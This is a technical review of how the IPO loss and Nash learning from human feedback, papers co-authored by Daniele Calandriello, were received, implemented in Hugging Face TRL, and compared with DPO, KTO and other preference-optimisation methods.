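# Reception and influence of Daniele Calandriello's work on IPO and Nash learning from human feedback

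## The IPO loss and the argument that DPO overfits

Daniele Calandriello is a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of three papers, from 2023 and 2024, on training language models from human preferences. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. One of the papers introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO), a loss function for learning directly from such comparisons. Another proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which treats the comparisons as a game between models. The third, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), showed that the two methods are closely linked.

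Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) set out IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and argued that its best-known rival, direct preference optimisation (DPO), overfits. They posted a preprint in October 2023 and published the paper the next year at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. Calandriello is fifth of the seven authors, all at Google DeepMind, and the paper has no statement of who did what.

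### Learning from preference pairs

The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one a human rater preferred. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call this distribution a policy, written π. Training should move the policy towards responses that raters like without damaging what the model already does well.

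The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that y is preferred to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than another is therefore preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher is preferred 95% of the time. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy πref. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/πref(y)) over the policy's own responses. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to πref.

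DPO does away with the reward model. The best policy for the second stage of RLHF has a known form, π(y) ∝ πref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), so one can turn the formula round and read a response's score off the policy itself, as τ · log(π(y)/πref(y)) plus a constant. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss on preference pairs alone:

DPO loss = −log σ(τ · h)

Here h is the log-ratio gap, which measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference policy does, in log-probability. DPO appeared in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were then struggling to get open-source versions of RLHF working, and that it took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work.

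In theory, DPO and RLHF share an optimum. Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false, provided that a best-fitting reward function exists. The equivalence also requires a policy that can represent any distribution. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, argues that with a finite number of parameters, DPO can fail and even produce a model worse than the one it started from.

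### One objective, two choices of Ψ

The theoretical core of the IPO paper is an objective written in terms of preference probabilities instead of scores. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′, and let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the data. For any non-decreasing function Ψ, the objective is

maximise E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ πref)

with y coming from the policy and y′ from μ. The solution has the same exponential form as before: π(y) is proportional to πref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over opponents y′.

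One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of y beating y′ is exactly r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. With this Ψ, the objective is therefore equivalent to the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same optimum.

Azar and colleagues object to the log-odds because a rise in win probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and a certain win has infinite value. They instead use the simplest bounded choice, the identity Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. The policy then maximises its average chance of beating a response from μ, minus the KL penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as the ordinary RLHF objective with a response's expected win probability as the reward.

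Getting from there to a usable loss takes three steps. At the optimum, the log-ratio gap between any two responses equals the difference in their average win probabilities divided by τ, so one can penalise the squared departure from that equation. Nobody knows the average win probabilities, but the authors show that one may replace their difference with the raw outcome of a single comparison (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and change the loss only by a constant. Each recorded pair then counts twice, once in each order, as (h − 1/τ)² and h². Averaging the two and dropping constants gives

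IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

The DPO loss always falls as h grows, whereas the IPO loss reaches its minimum at a finite value of h and rises beyond it.

### Why certainty is a problem for DPO

The paper's main example has two responses, y1 and y2, a uniform reference policy, and raters who always prefer y1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in score, so DPO's optimum gives y1 probability 1 whatever the regularisation strength τ. IPO's optimum still depends on τ. Y1's average win probability is 3/4 (it ties with itself and beats y2) and y2's is 1/4, so the optimum gives y1 probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1.

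Raters are often unanimous even when the true preference is not certain. If the true preference for y1 is 0.8 and the loss is computed from that number, DPO behaves well, and its optimum gives y1 probability 0.8 at τ = 1 and 0.53 at τ = 10. In practice, the loss is computed from a handful of labels. With three independent raters, the chance that all three prefer y1 is 0.8³ = 0.51, and the data then look the same as if the preference were certain. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets have a single rater or release only the aggregated verdict. The recorded preference for a typical prompt is therefore 0 or 1.

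Ordinary RLHF trains on the same labels, but the IPO paper argues that it suffers less because the reward model underfits them. A perfect fit would need infinite rewards, and in practice developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and moderate. A policy that optimises those scores stays nearer the reference. On this view, the reward model's underfitting protects the policy, and DPO loses that protection by removing the reward model. The account is plausible, but the paper has no experiment with a reward model to support it. Early stopping, which the paper also mentions, can limit overfitting in DPO. The 2024 paper on online preference optimisation repeats the argument more tentatively, saying only that this "may" happen.

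Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) made the argument more worrying in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They considered a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, as is nearly true of much real preference data. They proved that, for every regularisation strength τ, DPO's loss is lowest when the rejected responses have probability zero. The loss does not determine where the freed probability goes, so some optimal policies put nearly all of it on responses that appear nowhere in the data and almost none on the responses that raters chose. Changing τ can slow the approach to such a policy but does not change which policies are optimal.

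In practice, DPO training may not come close to the overfitted solution. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that when DPO's validation loss was at its lowest, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had corrected fewer than a tenth of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly.

### The paper's own simulations

Azar and colleagues trained no language model. Their central simulation has three actions, a, b and c, and compares each pair once: a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. The policy is a softmax over three numbers, which they trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, repeating each setting with 10 random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing a, at every τ they tried. IPO did not when the regularisation was strong. (Minimising its loss by hand for τ = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.)

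The choice of data matters because three comparisons among three actions can also form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The authors mention the cycle but set it aside. In a cycle, every action wins once and loses once, so DPO's optimum is the uniform reference policy. DPO's implicit reward differences grow without bound only when some action, or group of actions, never loses to the rest. Data with one labelled pair per prompt always meet this condition, so the ordered case is a fair warning for language models, even though other cases are possible.

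An appendix reports a larger test with 1,000 actions. Raters are indifferent between them, so the right policy is uniform. From 1,000 random comparisons, DPO pushed the probability of some actions that lost by chance down to e^(−57), and raising τ hardly helped. IPO was also wrong at low τ but came close to uniform as τ rose. In a version with 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as data accumulated, but IPO needed a fraction of the samples. So the disagreement is about scarce data, because DPO also approaches the right policy given enough comparisons of the same responses, though language model datasets rarely contain that many.

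"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that these minimal experiments were "sufficient to prove that IPO is better suited to learn from sampled preferences", and left language models to future work. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments don't establish which loss yields better answers from a large network that shares its parameters across prompts and is trained with early stopping. They do show that τ continues to constrain IPO's solution and can stop constraining DPO's. But in the 1,000-action test the correct answer was the reference policy itself, so the method that stays closer to the reference was bound to look better.

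One further example does not follow from the explanation that the authors give for it. It has four actions and a uniform reference, with these win probabilities for the row action against the column action:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

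Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y4, which loses to no other action, while DPO picks y1, because y1's 0.99 win rate against y2 skews the result. But DPO's loss is lowest when each action's average win rate under the fitted Bradley–Terry model equals its average win rate in the data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) derive this condition in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. Since a higher score always means a higher fitted win rate, the scores must follow the order of the observed win rates. This ordering is the Borda count of voting theory. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) contains a theorem to the same effect for Bradley–Terry reward models, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces. If all pairs are equally common, the row sums determine the order, and y4 comes first under DPO as well. The two methods would then differ in how strongly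 they favor y4, since solving for τ = 0.1 gives it a probability of about 0.78 under IPO and above 0.999 under DPO.

The published split is possible, but it depends on how the authors drew the pairs, which they do not report. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution, the split cannot occur in the limit of large data, because both losses then rank actions by the same average win rates. It can occur if some pairs are more common than others. If the y1–y2 comparison is 100 times as common as each of the others, DPO's optimum puts y1 first, while IPO's narrowly keeps y4 first. The published example is weak evidence about the two losses in general.

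### Later objections to the IPO loss

The IPO loss constrains the relative probability of two responses but does not fix the probability of each one. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argued that KL regularisation therefore fails in IPO as it does in DPO whenever the data leave out some responses, which is almost always. The IPO paper acknowledges the mathematical point in an appendix, and its uniqueness theorem assumes that the data cover every response the reference policy can produce. Suppose there are three responses and a uniform reference, the data compare only y1 and y2, and y1 always wins. At τ = 1, the policies (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.0062, 0.0038, 0.99) both have zero loss, although the second nearly always gives the response that nobody rated. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a formal version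 of this result, in which some of the policies with the lowest possible IPO loss on the data have unbounded KL divergence from the reference.

How much this matters depends on where training starts. IPO starts from the reference policy, and in a softmax over three logits, the loss has no gradient with respect to y3's logit, so plain gradient descent would leave y3's probability at about 0.33, almost where it began. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, where an update that changes the probabilities of y1 and y2 also changes those of other responses. Jiang and colleagues proposed an extra term that rewards the policy for keeping high probability on the data behind the reference model.

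Another criticism is that IPO can fail to correct pairs that the reference policy already ranks wrongly. IPO's target is a fixed shift relative to the reference, 1/(2τ), which at τ = 0.1 is 5 nats (units of natural logarithm). If the reference favours the rejected response by 8 nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it by 3, making it about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues proved that whenever the reference favours the wrong response by more than 1/(2τ), a policy with zero loss also ranks the pair wrongly. Gaps of that size are not unusual, because a response's log-probability is a sum over all its words. Chen and colleagues suggest using a smaller τ or a target that varies from pair to pair.

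A defender of IPO could answer that this is what regularisation is for, since a policy that must stay near its reference cannot reverse all of the reference's rankings. Chen, Malladi and colleagues themselves do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. The calculation does show, however, that τ has a different meaning in the two methods. For two responses with a known preference of 0.8 and τ = 0.1, DPO's optimum shifts the gap by 13.9 nats and IPO's by 3, so using the same τ for both does not compare them at equal strength.

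The last objection is that IPO's optimum depends on how the responses were sampled, because a response's average win probability depends on its opponents. Suppose that A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and that B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. If all three are equally common in the data and the reference policy is uniform, IPO ranks B first because B beats C so often. A ranks first only if C makes up less than a ninth of the sampled responses. Chen, He and colleagues proved that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first in every case, though for each set of preferences with such a winner, some distribution does. That distribution gives more weight to the stronger responses, but finding it requires knowing something about the preferences beforehand.

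DPO's optimum also depends on how responses are sampled, unless preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Even when they do, IPO's optimum still depends on sampling, which changes the sizes of the gaps between responses but not their order. This is a drawback of dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption, but only for those who believe the assumption.

The dependence becomes more serious when developers repeatedly collect new comparisons from the model they have just trained and train on them again. Chen, He and colleagues analysed such loops, in which the current policy supplies some of the next round's responses and may also replace part of the reference. With cyclic preferences the policy can oscillate without settling, and with strongly ordered ones it can collapse onto a single response. They then simulated the loop on four-response preference tables built from human ratings in Nvidia's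 HelpSteer dataset. Of these tables, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 were strongly ordered. Oscillation and collapse both grew with larger updates, more sampling from the current policy, and a reference that followed the policy more closely. Each simulated policy consisted of only four probabilities, so the speed of any such drift in a real model remains unknown. They found the same two failures in a parallel analysis of DPO, so changing the loss would not by itself prevent them.

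## IPO in Hugging Face TRL and in comparisons with DPO and KTO

Azar and colleagues did not test IPO on language models, but others did, and many of those tests used TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models on examples, preferences or rewards. Kashif Rasul, who had contributed the library's DPO trainer, added the IPO loss to version 0.7.5 in December 2023, two months after the preprint. In the release notes, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*, Hugging Face described IPO as a version of DPO that generalises better.

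Users can switch to IPO by setting `loss_type="ipo"` in TRL's DPO trainer. They can keep the same preference pairs, reference policy and other training settings, which makes IPO an easy baseline to add to an existing DPO experiment. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation still listed IPO as one of 15 loss types. The default was DPO's own logistic loss, called "sigmoid".

Other libraries adopted the IPO option from TRL. PyTorch offered it in torchtune 0.2, and the chip company Cerebras offers it in its model library. Both credit TRL's code as the basis of their DPO losses. Axolotl is a tool that runs TRL's trainers from a configuration file. Until 2026, its users could choose only two of TRL's DPO losses, the default and IPO, according to BrownianNotion (2026), a contributor to the project. This support shows that people could train a model with IPO without writing any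 code, but not how many did.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of settings for reproducing published work, lists a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 90 for IPO. These settings come from the IPO paper, whose experiments optimized a handful of parameters rather than a neural network. Most of the other DPO-style losses on the page have learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, thousands of times lower. Using the IPO settings to train a language model would probably ruin the model.

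### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

TRL's first version of the IPO loss used the log-probability of a whole response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). In January 2024, Hugging Face published *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods*, a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO in which IPO performed poorly. The team then consulted the researchers who developed IPO, concluded that the loss should use the average over tokens instead of the sum, corrected the code and reran the experiments. This time IPO performed about as well as DPO. The release notes for TRL 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, mention the correction in one line. In March 2024, Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* still directed readers to the development version of the library because of the discrepancy.

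Averaging has a large effect on the target. TRL's beta is the τ of the IPO paper, so the loss pulls the log-ratio gap towards 1/(2 × beta). With averaging, that target applies to the difference between two per-token averages. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the target for the gap between the whole responses is therefore 200 times larger.

| beta | Target, 1/(2 × beta) | Whole-response gap if summed | Whole-response gap if averaged |
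|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 50 nats | 10,000 nats |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.56 nats | 111 nats |

At beta = 0.1, a policy can meet the summed target by changing the probability of each of the 400 tokens by a little over 1%. Its output would be almost the same as the reference model's, which may be why the uncorrected runs gained so little.

The averaged target is much larger, at 5 nats per token. Suppose the reference policy gives the tokens of the chosen response an average log-probability of −1. Even a policy certain of every token could raise that average only to zero, a gain of 1 nat. The other 4 nats per token would have to come from the rejected response, whose tokens would each become about 55 times less likely. Hugging Face describes a similar pattern in ordinary DPO training, where the gap between chosen and rejected responses usually widens because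 the rejected ones become less likely, not because the chosen ones become more likely.

At beta = 0.01, the averaged target is so distant that its exact location hardly affects training. The slope of the squared loss is twice the distance to the target, so as the average gap grows from 0 to 1 nat per token, the slope changes only from −100 to −98. Training therefore applies a nearly constant push to widen the gap, whereas DPO's push fades as the gap grows. The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves, although Azar and colleagues had proposed IPO so that τ would determine this. At small values of beta, the correction that made IPO competitive in practice thus removed most of its theoretical distinctiveness.

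It is also doubtful that the paper prescribes averaging. In March 2026, Hugging Face's documentation still described the IPO loss as averaged "as per the paper". But the paper derives the loss for the probability of a whole response, which for a language model means summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. The paper's simulations used single actions, for which the sum and the average are equal, so they could not have favoured either version. The authors' advice to Hugging Face is good evidence of what they had found to work, but the theorems do not cover averaging without some adjustment.

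One adjustment is to define a second distribution that gives each response a probability proportional to π(y)^(1/|y|), where |y| is its length in tokens. The averaged loss is the IPO loss for this altered distribution, because the normalising constants cancel when one response's log-probability is subtracted from the other's. The guarantees then hold for the altered distribution, but users sample from π itself, and a shift of 5 nats in the altered distribution can correspond to a shift of 1,000 nats in π.

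Hugging Face has since rewritten the IPO entry in its documentation. The August 2026 version no longer mentions averaging, so users have to read the code to learn the scale on which beta works. Copies of the loss need the same check. Torchtune's loss function, for example, receives log-probabilities computed elsewhere in the program, so anyone who copied only the loss would not have copied the correction.

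### The Hugging Face sweep

The comparison that exposed the problem also included Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs no pairs because it trains on single responses that people have marked good or bad. KTO raises the policy's log-ratio for good responses and lowers it for bad ones, measured against a moving baseline. It scores gains and losses on a curve that flattens out as they get larger, as human judgements of value do in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory.

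Hugging Face started from two 7-billion-parameter chat models. One was the supervised version of Zephyr, which the team trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements. The other was OpenHermes-2.5, with preference pairs based on the OpenOrca dataset. The recipe, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, lists three losses and ten values of beta (0.01, then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1) at a fixed learning rate, for a total of 60 runs across the two models. The team scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Hugging Face released the OpenHermes data and models in a collection called *comparing dpo with ipo and kto*.

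After the correction, DPO and IPO reached similar scores, and both did better than KTO. For Zephyr, all three losses did best at beta = 0.01, the smallest value tested, while for OpenHermes the best value depended on the loss.

The tie between DPO and IPO is less informative than a sweep of this size suggests. The same beta has very different effects in a loss that sums and a loss that averages. The best Zephyr runs used the smallest beta tested, so an even smaller value might have been better for any of the three methods. At that beta, 0.01, IPO's target has almost no effect. For KTO, the sweep used TRL's paired variant, which takes the two responses in a preference pair as its good and bad examples. This allows an even comparison on the same data, but it puts KTO at a disadvantage by leaving out the case it was designed for, in which no pairs exist.

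### Later comparisons

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, in *Insights into Alignment*, a preprint of 2024 that appeared in a revised version in 2025, asked how far these methods depend on supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model first learns to imitate good answers. They trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without that step. The preprint gives these MT-Bench scores, where CPO is contrastive preference optimisation, a method that needs no reference policy:

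| | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With supervised fine-tuning | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| Without it | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |

IPO came last in both rows, and without fine-tuning it lost half its score. The reference policy is only part of the explanation. Both IPO and DPO learn a change relative to it, and a raw pretrained model is a poor reference because it has not learned to answer questions. But KTO also uses a reference policy, and its score fell by only about half a point. The published version of the study covers 13 benchmarks and adds a third set-up, in which training starts from an instruction-tuned model. Saeidi and colleagues found there that a small part of the training data was often enough to get close to the best performance.

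Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) put more effort into tuning the competing methods in *SimPO*, which proposes a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens and uses no reference policy. They searched over learning rates and regularisation strengths for every method, with base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and corrects the score for length. On this benchmark, DPO beat IPO in all four set-ups, by roughly three to seven percentage points, while IPO scored higher than KTO in some set-ups and lower in others. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, IPO beat DPO for the Llama base model and was practically level with it for the instruction-tuned Mistral. SimPO had the best AlpacaEval score in every set-up, as one would expect in the paper that introduced it, but Meng, Xia and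 Chen had no obvious reason to favour DPO over IPO.

IPO did better in a larger benchmark, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), which compared 17 algorithms, each extensively tuned, on summarising Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. It ranked IPO and DPO among the five algorithms that performed best consistently. The other three were the reinforcement learning algorithms Reinforce and GRPO, and best-of-N, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores came from a 2-billion-parameter reward model and a set of rules, so they measure how well an algorithm optimises a known target, which is not quite the same as whether people prefer the result.

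In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) argued that a loss function's effect is not fixed, which would reconcile these results. They gave each method the same supervised starting point and a tunable regularisation strength, and found that methods considered weaker caught up. The only sizeable difference left was that losses that score each response separately did worse than losses that compare two responses, such as DPO and IPO. Among the losses that compare responses, the exact formula mattered little.

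The 2024 scores come from small models at an early stage of this research. During that period, the scale of one widely used IPO implementation changed by a factor of several hundred, and the amount of tuning varied between studies. Any of these could explain a gap of half a point on MT-Bench. No comparison has found the consistent advantage for IPO that the argument about overfitting would suggest.

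### Whether overfitting harms language models

IPO's missing advantage needs explaining, because the mathematics behind the argument is correct. DPO's optimal policy on typical data is degenerate, giving rejected responses a probability of zero. This matters in practice only if training comes near that policy and the answers get worse as it does. Both conditions can be tested, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for the theorem.

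The best-known test came by chance in *Zephyr*, where Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback. After one pass through the data, the model classified every training pair correctly, which they called overfitting. Yet its scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval did not suffer, and their strongest model came from three passes. Longer DPO training did hurt performance when the supervised stage before it had lasted more than one pass.

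Perfect accuracy in TRL is a much weaker condition than the degenerate optimum, which requires an infinite log-ratio gap. TRL counts a pair as correct when the gap is above zero, meaning that the policy favours the chosen response even slightly more than the reference does. TRL's definition also resolves an apparent contradiction with the finding of Chen, Malladi and colleagues that DPO corrects few wrong rankings. They tested whether the policy itself gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and a pair that TRL counts as correct can fail that test if the reference strongly favours the rejected response.

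DPO's training also slows as the gap h widens, because the slope of its loss is proportional to σ(−τh). With τ = 0.1 and a gap of 50 nats, the slope is only about 1.3% of its initial value. In the simplest case, plain gradient descent widens the gap only logarithmically with the number of steps. The IPO paper's simulation did reach the degenerate policy, but with a learning rate tens of thousands of times higher than is usual for language models. A few passes through a preference dataset at a normal learning rate stop far short of that policy.

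Zephyr's scores also do not prove that the extra training was harmless. Lambert, one of its co-authors, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* (2023) that differences of this size on MT-Bench are often within the noise. He thought it "a little premature" to speak of overfitting, but granted that the word described the behaviour reasonably well, since more DPO on UltraFeedback kept raising scores on AlpacaEval and similar tests of general impression. Scores on a benchmark that rewards the style of the training data may keep rising while other abilities decline.

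Rafailov and colleagues (2024) looked for the decline directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, an older method whose hinge loss becomes zero once the gap is large enough. They varied the regularisation strength, saved checkpoints during a single pass through the data, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved away from the reference, its win rate rose and then fell. With weak regularisation, the best checkpoint often came early in the pass.

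Training too far does make answers worse, but the degenerate optimum is a poor explanation for it. The decline began long before any policy could have come near an infinite gap, and it also appeared under IPO and SLiC, whose losses do not require one. A more likely cause, as in ordinary RLHF, is that the preference data are an imperfect guide to quality. A policy trained far enough on them begins to exploit their errors, and a finite target for the gap does not correct those errors.

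Rafailov and colleagues did find IPO less prone to the decline, and at the same regularisation strength it stayed closer to the reference. That supports Azar and colleagues up to a point. But a method that moves less will also deteriorate less, and equal values of τ do not hold the two losses to equal strength. While the gap is small, one can expand the DPO loss as

−log σ(τh) ≈ log 2 − τh/2 + τ²h²/8

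which, apart from a constant, equals (τ²/8)(h − 2/τ)². At the beginning of training, DPO therefore behaves like an IPO loss with a target of 2/τ, four times IPO's own target of 1/(2τ) if both sum over tokens. The two come apart only once the gap has grown well past 1/τ. A fair test would compare policies that have moved equally far from the reference, whatever value of τ took them there.

In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues treat DPO, IPO and SLiC as members of one family, in which each loss applies a different convex function to the log-ratio gap. Calandriello is fourth of the ten authors, six of whom had also worked on IPO. In a controlled experiment, they found that losses in this family achieved similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference policy, although each needed a different regularisation strength.

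## Nash learning and the self-play methods that followed

The original IPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and its solution depends on which responses that set contains. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons, instead of using a fixed opponent. Munos, Valko and colleagues set out the idea in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a December 2023 preprint published in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Calandriello is third of the 18 authors, one of nine credited with equal contributions and one of four named as contacts.

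### The game

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a rater prefers the first. Developers can build one by prompting a language model to choose between two answers, then fine-tuning it on human comparisons. Because a preference model does not score responses individually, it can represent cyclic preferences.

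Two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that its response wins, minus a penalty for its own distance from the reference policy and plus the same penalty for its opponent:

payoff(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ πref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ πref)

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. Without the KL terms, no other policy beats an equilibrium policy more than half the time.

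"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" illustrates how its approach differs from RLHF with three responses and three groups of raters. Each group cares about only one pair: the first prefers y2 to y1, the second y1 to y3, and the third y3 to y2. If the groups make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of raters, the majority preferences form a cycle. The Nash equilibrium gives y1 and y2 a probability of 34.8% each and y3 30.3%. A reward model scores y1 slightly above the others, so a policy that only maximises reward always answers y1. Much of this contrast comes from leaving out the KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, RLHF's optimum would give y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of about 44%, 24% and 32%.

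### One step of Nash-MD

A policy that trains only against its current self can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always switches to the move that beats the last one. In many older algorithms for such games, only the average of all past policies converges, and using that average with language models would mean storing every past version. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (for mirror descent, an optimisation method) so that the last policy converges.

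Each step has two parts. The algorithm first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, where η is the step size:

πmix(y) ∝ πt(y)^(1 − ητ) · πref(y)^(ητ)

It then raises the probability of responses that do well against that mixture:

πt+1(y) ∝ πmix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πmix))

Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and A beats B 80% of the time. The reference policy is uniform, τ = 0.25 and η = 1. At equilibrium, A has a probability of 0.77. If the current policy gives A a probability of 0.9, mixing it with the reference lowers that to 0.84, and the second part of the update raises it to 0.875. Further steps bring it down to 0.77.

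With a step size that shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound shrinks as O(1/T) but is weak when τ is small. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats takes about 8,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01. The theorem assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for every response, and exact knowledge of the win probabilities.

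Nash-MD-PG, the version for neural networks, uses policy gradients. It samples one response from the current policy and one from the mixture, and rewards the first according to its chance of beating the second, minus the KL penalty. In the theorem, the reference's weight in the mixture, β, shrinks towards zero, but Nash-MD-PG keeps it constant. It also departs from the theorem by mixing the two models' predictions one token at a time, because nobody can sample exactly from a geometric mixture of whole responses.

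Keeping the mixture weight β constant also changes where training converges. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* later showed that the mixture, rather than the trained policy, is then the equilibrium of a game with regularisation strength τ/(1 − β). At β = 0.125, this increases the regularisation strength by only about 14%.

### The summarisation test

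Munos and colleagues tried Nash-MD-PG on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as judge. The judge preferred its summaries to those of an RLHF baseline at these rates:

| Mixture weight | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference as the only opponent) | 14.8% |

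Training mostly against the reference clearly works badly, since a policy that already beats the reference nearly every time has little more to learn from it. Among the small weights, the results vary with no obvious pattern, so the 59.8% probably partly reflects picking the best of several runs. The authors warn that their aim was "not to show the superiority" of any method. The two approaches used different learned models, one of preferences and one of rewards, which might differ in quality, and the authors had not tuned the settings for each algorithm.

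### Online IPO and IPO-MD

The IPO and NLHF papers share most of their main authors. In a 2024 paper on online preference optimisation, Calandriello, Daniel Guo and their colleagues showed how to get from one method to the other, although the two look unrelated. IPO fits a squared loss to stored pairs, while NLHF is formulated as a game. Calandriello and Guo were equal first authors of the 2024 paper, and Calandriello was also its corresponding author.

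The change to IPO is small. Instead of taking pairs from a dataset, online IPO samples both responses from the current policy and has a preference model label them. Offline IPO's solution is the best reply to whatever distribution produced the data. When the policy itself produces the data, the solution must be a best reply to itself:

π(y) ∝ πref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

This is the equilibrium condition of the NLHF game.

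The link between online IPO and self-play holds for each update as well as for the end point. The gradient of the squared loss multiplies the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients by the loss's distance from its target. If both responses come from the current policy, the terms that involve only the other response average to zero. Apart from a constant factor, the remaining terms are the self-play update, which raises each response's log-probability in proportion to its win rate minus τ times its log-ratio to the reference. Online DPO lacks this property. With two responses, its solution differs from the equilibrium unless raters are exactly indifferent.

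The updates from a single sample still differ, because online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses while Nash-MD-PG adjusts only one. Adjusting both can make the gradient less noisy. IPO-MD also samples both responses from Nash-MD's mixture of the current and reference policies. It reaches the same end point as Nash-MD-PG with the same mixture weight, but by a different path.

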